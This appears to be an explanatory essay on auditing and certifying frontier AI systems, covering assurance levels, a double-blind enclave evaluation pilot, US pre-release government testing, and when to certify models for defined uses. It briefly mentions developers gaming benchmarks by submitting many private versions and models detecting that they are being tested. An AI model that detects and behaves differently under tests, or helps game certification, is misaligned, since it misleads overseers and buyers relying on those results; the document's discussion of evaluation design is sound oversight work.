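Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular audits of the leading developers. Auditors would see confidential material and examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels:

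| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Baseline for all leading developers |
| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on company statements, a review of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

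An assurance level describes how far readers can trust the audit, whereas a safety integrity level limits the failure rate. A level 4 audit could therefore establish beyond reasonable doubt that a system fails once in ten tasks.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire when those assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major update. They also want companies to disclose what they pay auditors, and an official body to audit the auditors, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million and that Brundage expects accounting and testing firms or start-ups to do most of the auditing. AVERI's funders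 include the AI Underwriting Company, and its donors include current and former employees of leading developers, so it will also have to be open about its own ties.

### Secret questions for a secret model

An outside tester of a closed model usually has to send test questions to the developer's computers, where they could end up in later training data. The developer could instead hand over the model, but rarely does. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot that avoids both, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026).

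Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals* how to run the test in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the cloud company can't read it. The processor signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the tester each check that this fingerprint matches the one they expect, and only then upload the model and the questions. Each approves the other's code before it runs. Either can hide part of its code if the hidden part uses only approved functions that can't send data out.

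AVERI used the system to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unreleased questions from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions. An earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five benchmark questions.

The protection in the pilot was incomplete. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code because Google's software contained proprietary parts that the team couldn't replace in time, but it agreed to go ahead. The tester also had to rely on Google, the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions, to sign and verify the report on what the enclave was running. The model was small enough for a single graphics processor, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues found that the main obstacles were legal agreements and code review rather than computing power.

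The pilot showed that two organisations could run such a test, but the technical report gives no safety scores. Keeping the questions secret would make a score harder to inflate, but it wouldn't make the questions representative of real use. A model may also detect a test as easily inside an enclave as outside one.

### US government access before release

The US government tests some leading models before the public can use them. AI CERTs' *AI Policy* reports that CAISI announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic already took part on similar terms.

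An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. After these interventions, companies may not regard the tests as optional.

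The criteria are not public. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were withholding information about the framework. Officials have good reasons to keep some test questions secret, especially those about weapons, but less reason to hide which risks the tests cover or what result would delay a release. Without that information, a hospital or bank can't use a model's release as evidence about its reliability.

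Thirty days would be long enough for useful measurement. If a model completed 10,000 tasks a day throughout without a failure, the government could show with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than about once in 100,000 of those tasks. The result would apply only to the kinds of task the government had chosen.

### Certify now or wait

The main reason to start certifying AI systems now is to help buyers. A hospital choosing between two assistants mostly sees scores from the developers' own tests, often run at different settings. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that evaluate their own systems. Delaying certification doesn't keep unproven systems out of use, since people are already using them. And certifiers can learn which tests predict failures only by approving some systems and recording how they later perform.

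People who would rather wait worry that buyers will trust a certificate more than the tests deserve. The Princeton researchers want assessment before deployment, but they report that the field has no agreed way to measure an agent's reliability beyond accuracy, and that errors in benchmarks distort the results. A certificate also gives developers a reason to game the test. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tried 27 private versions of its model on a public ranking and published the best. Suppose a certificate required 300 tasks without a failure. A model that fails an average of once in 100 tasks would pass about 5 percent of the time. If its developer could submit 27 equally unreliable versions, at least one would pass about 74 percent of the time.

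Certifiers can prevent much of this by registering every attempt in advance, publishing failures, using new secret questions each time, and making certificates expire when the model changes. These rules make scores more trustworthy, but a test of office tasks still won't show how reliable a model is in a clinic.

The better answer to that objection is to certify one defined use at a time, as the FDA does with medical devices. A certificate might cover one version of an assistant, at stated settings, that drafts discharge letters for adult patients, with a doctor reviewing each letter. The claim could be that the doctor misses a serious error in fewer than 1 letter in 1,000. This claim has definite operating conditions and covers the joint system of assistant and doctor. Testers could check it with about 3,000 reviewed letters if the doctor missed no serious errors in them.

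Sceptics can reply that this doesn't scale. If a developer wanted certificates for 50 uses, each with 3,000 test tasks, and updated the model every month, reviewers would have to check 1.8 million results a year. At ten minutes each, that would take about 170 people working full time. Users would also stray outside the certified use, for example by asking the letter-writing assistant about doses.

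Both problems are manageable if certification is limited to the few uses where errors do real harm and justify the cost of testing. A hospital can keep a certified version for a year instead of updating monthly, or agree with the certifier in advance on a shorter test for small changes, as makers of medical devices can. The hospital can also restrict which requests the assistant accepts and record how often people try other requests.

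For such uses, certification can reasonably start now where failures are common enough to measure and experts can recognise them. Certifying that a general-purpose model is reliable in every use would have to wait. Better benchmarks alone wouldn't make it possible, because there would still be no agreed mix of tasks to test.
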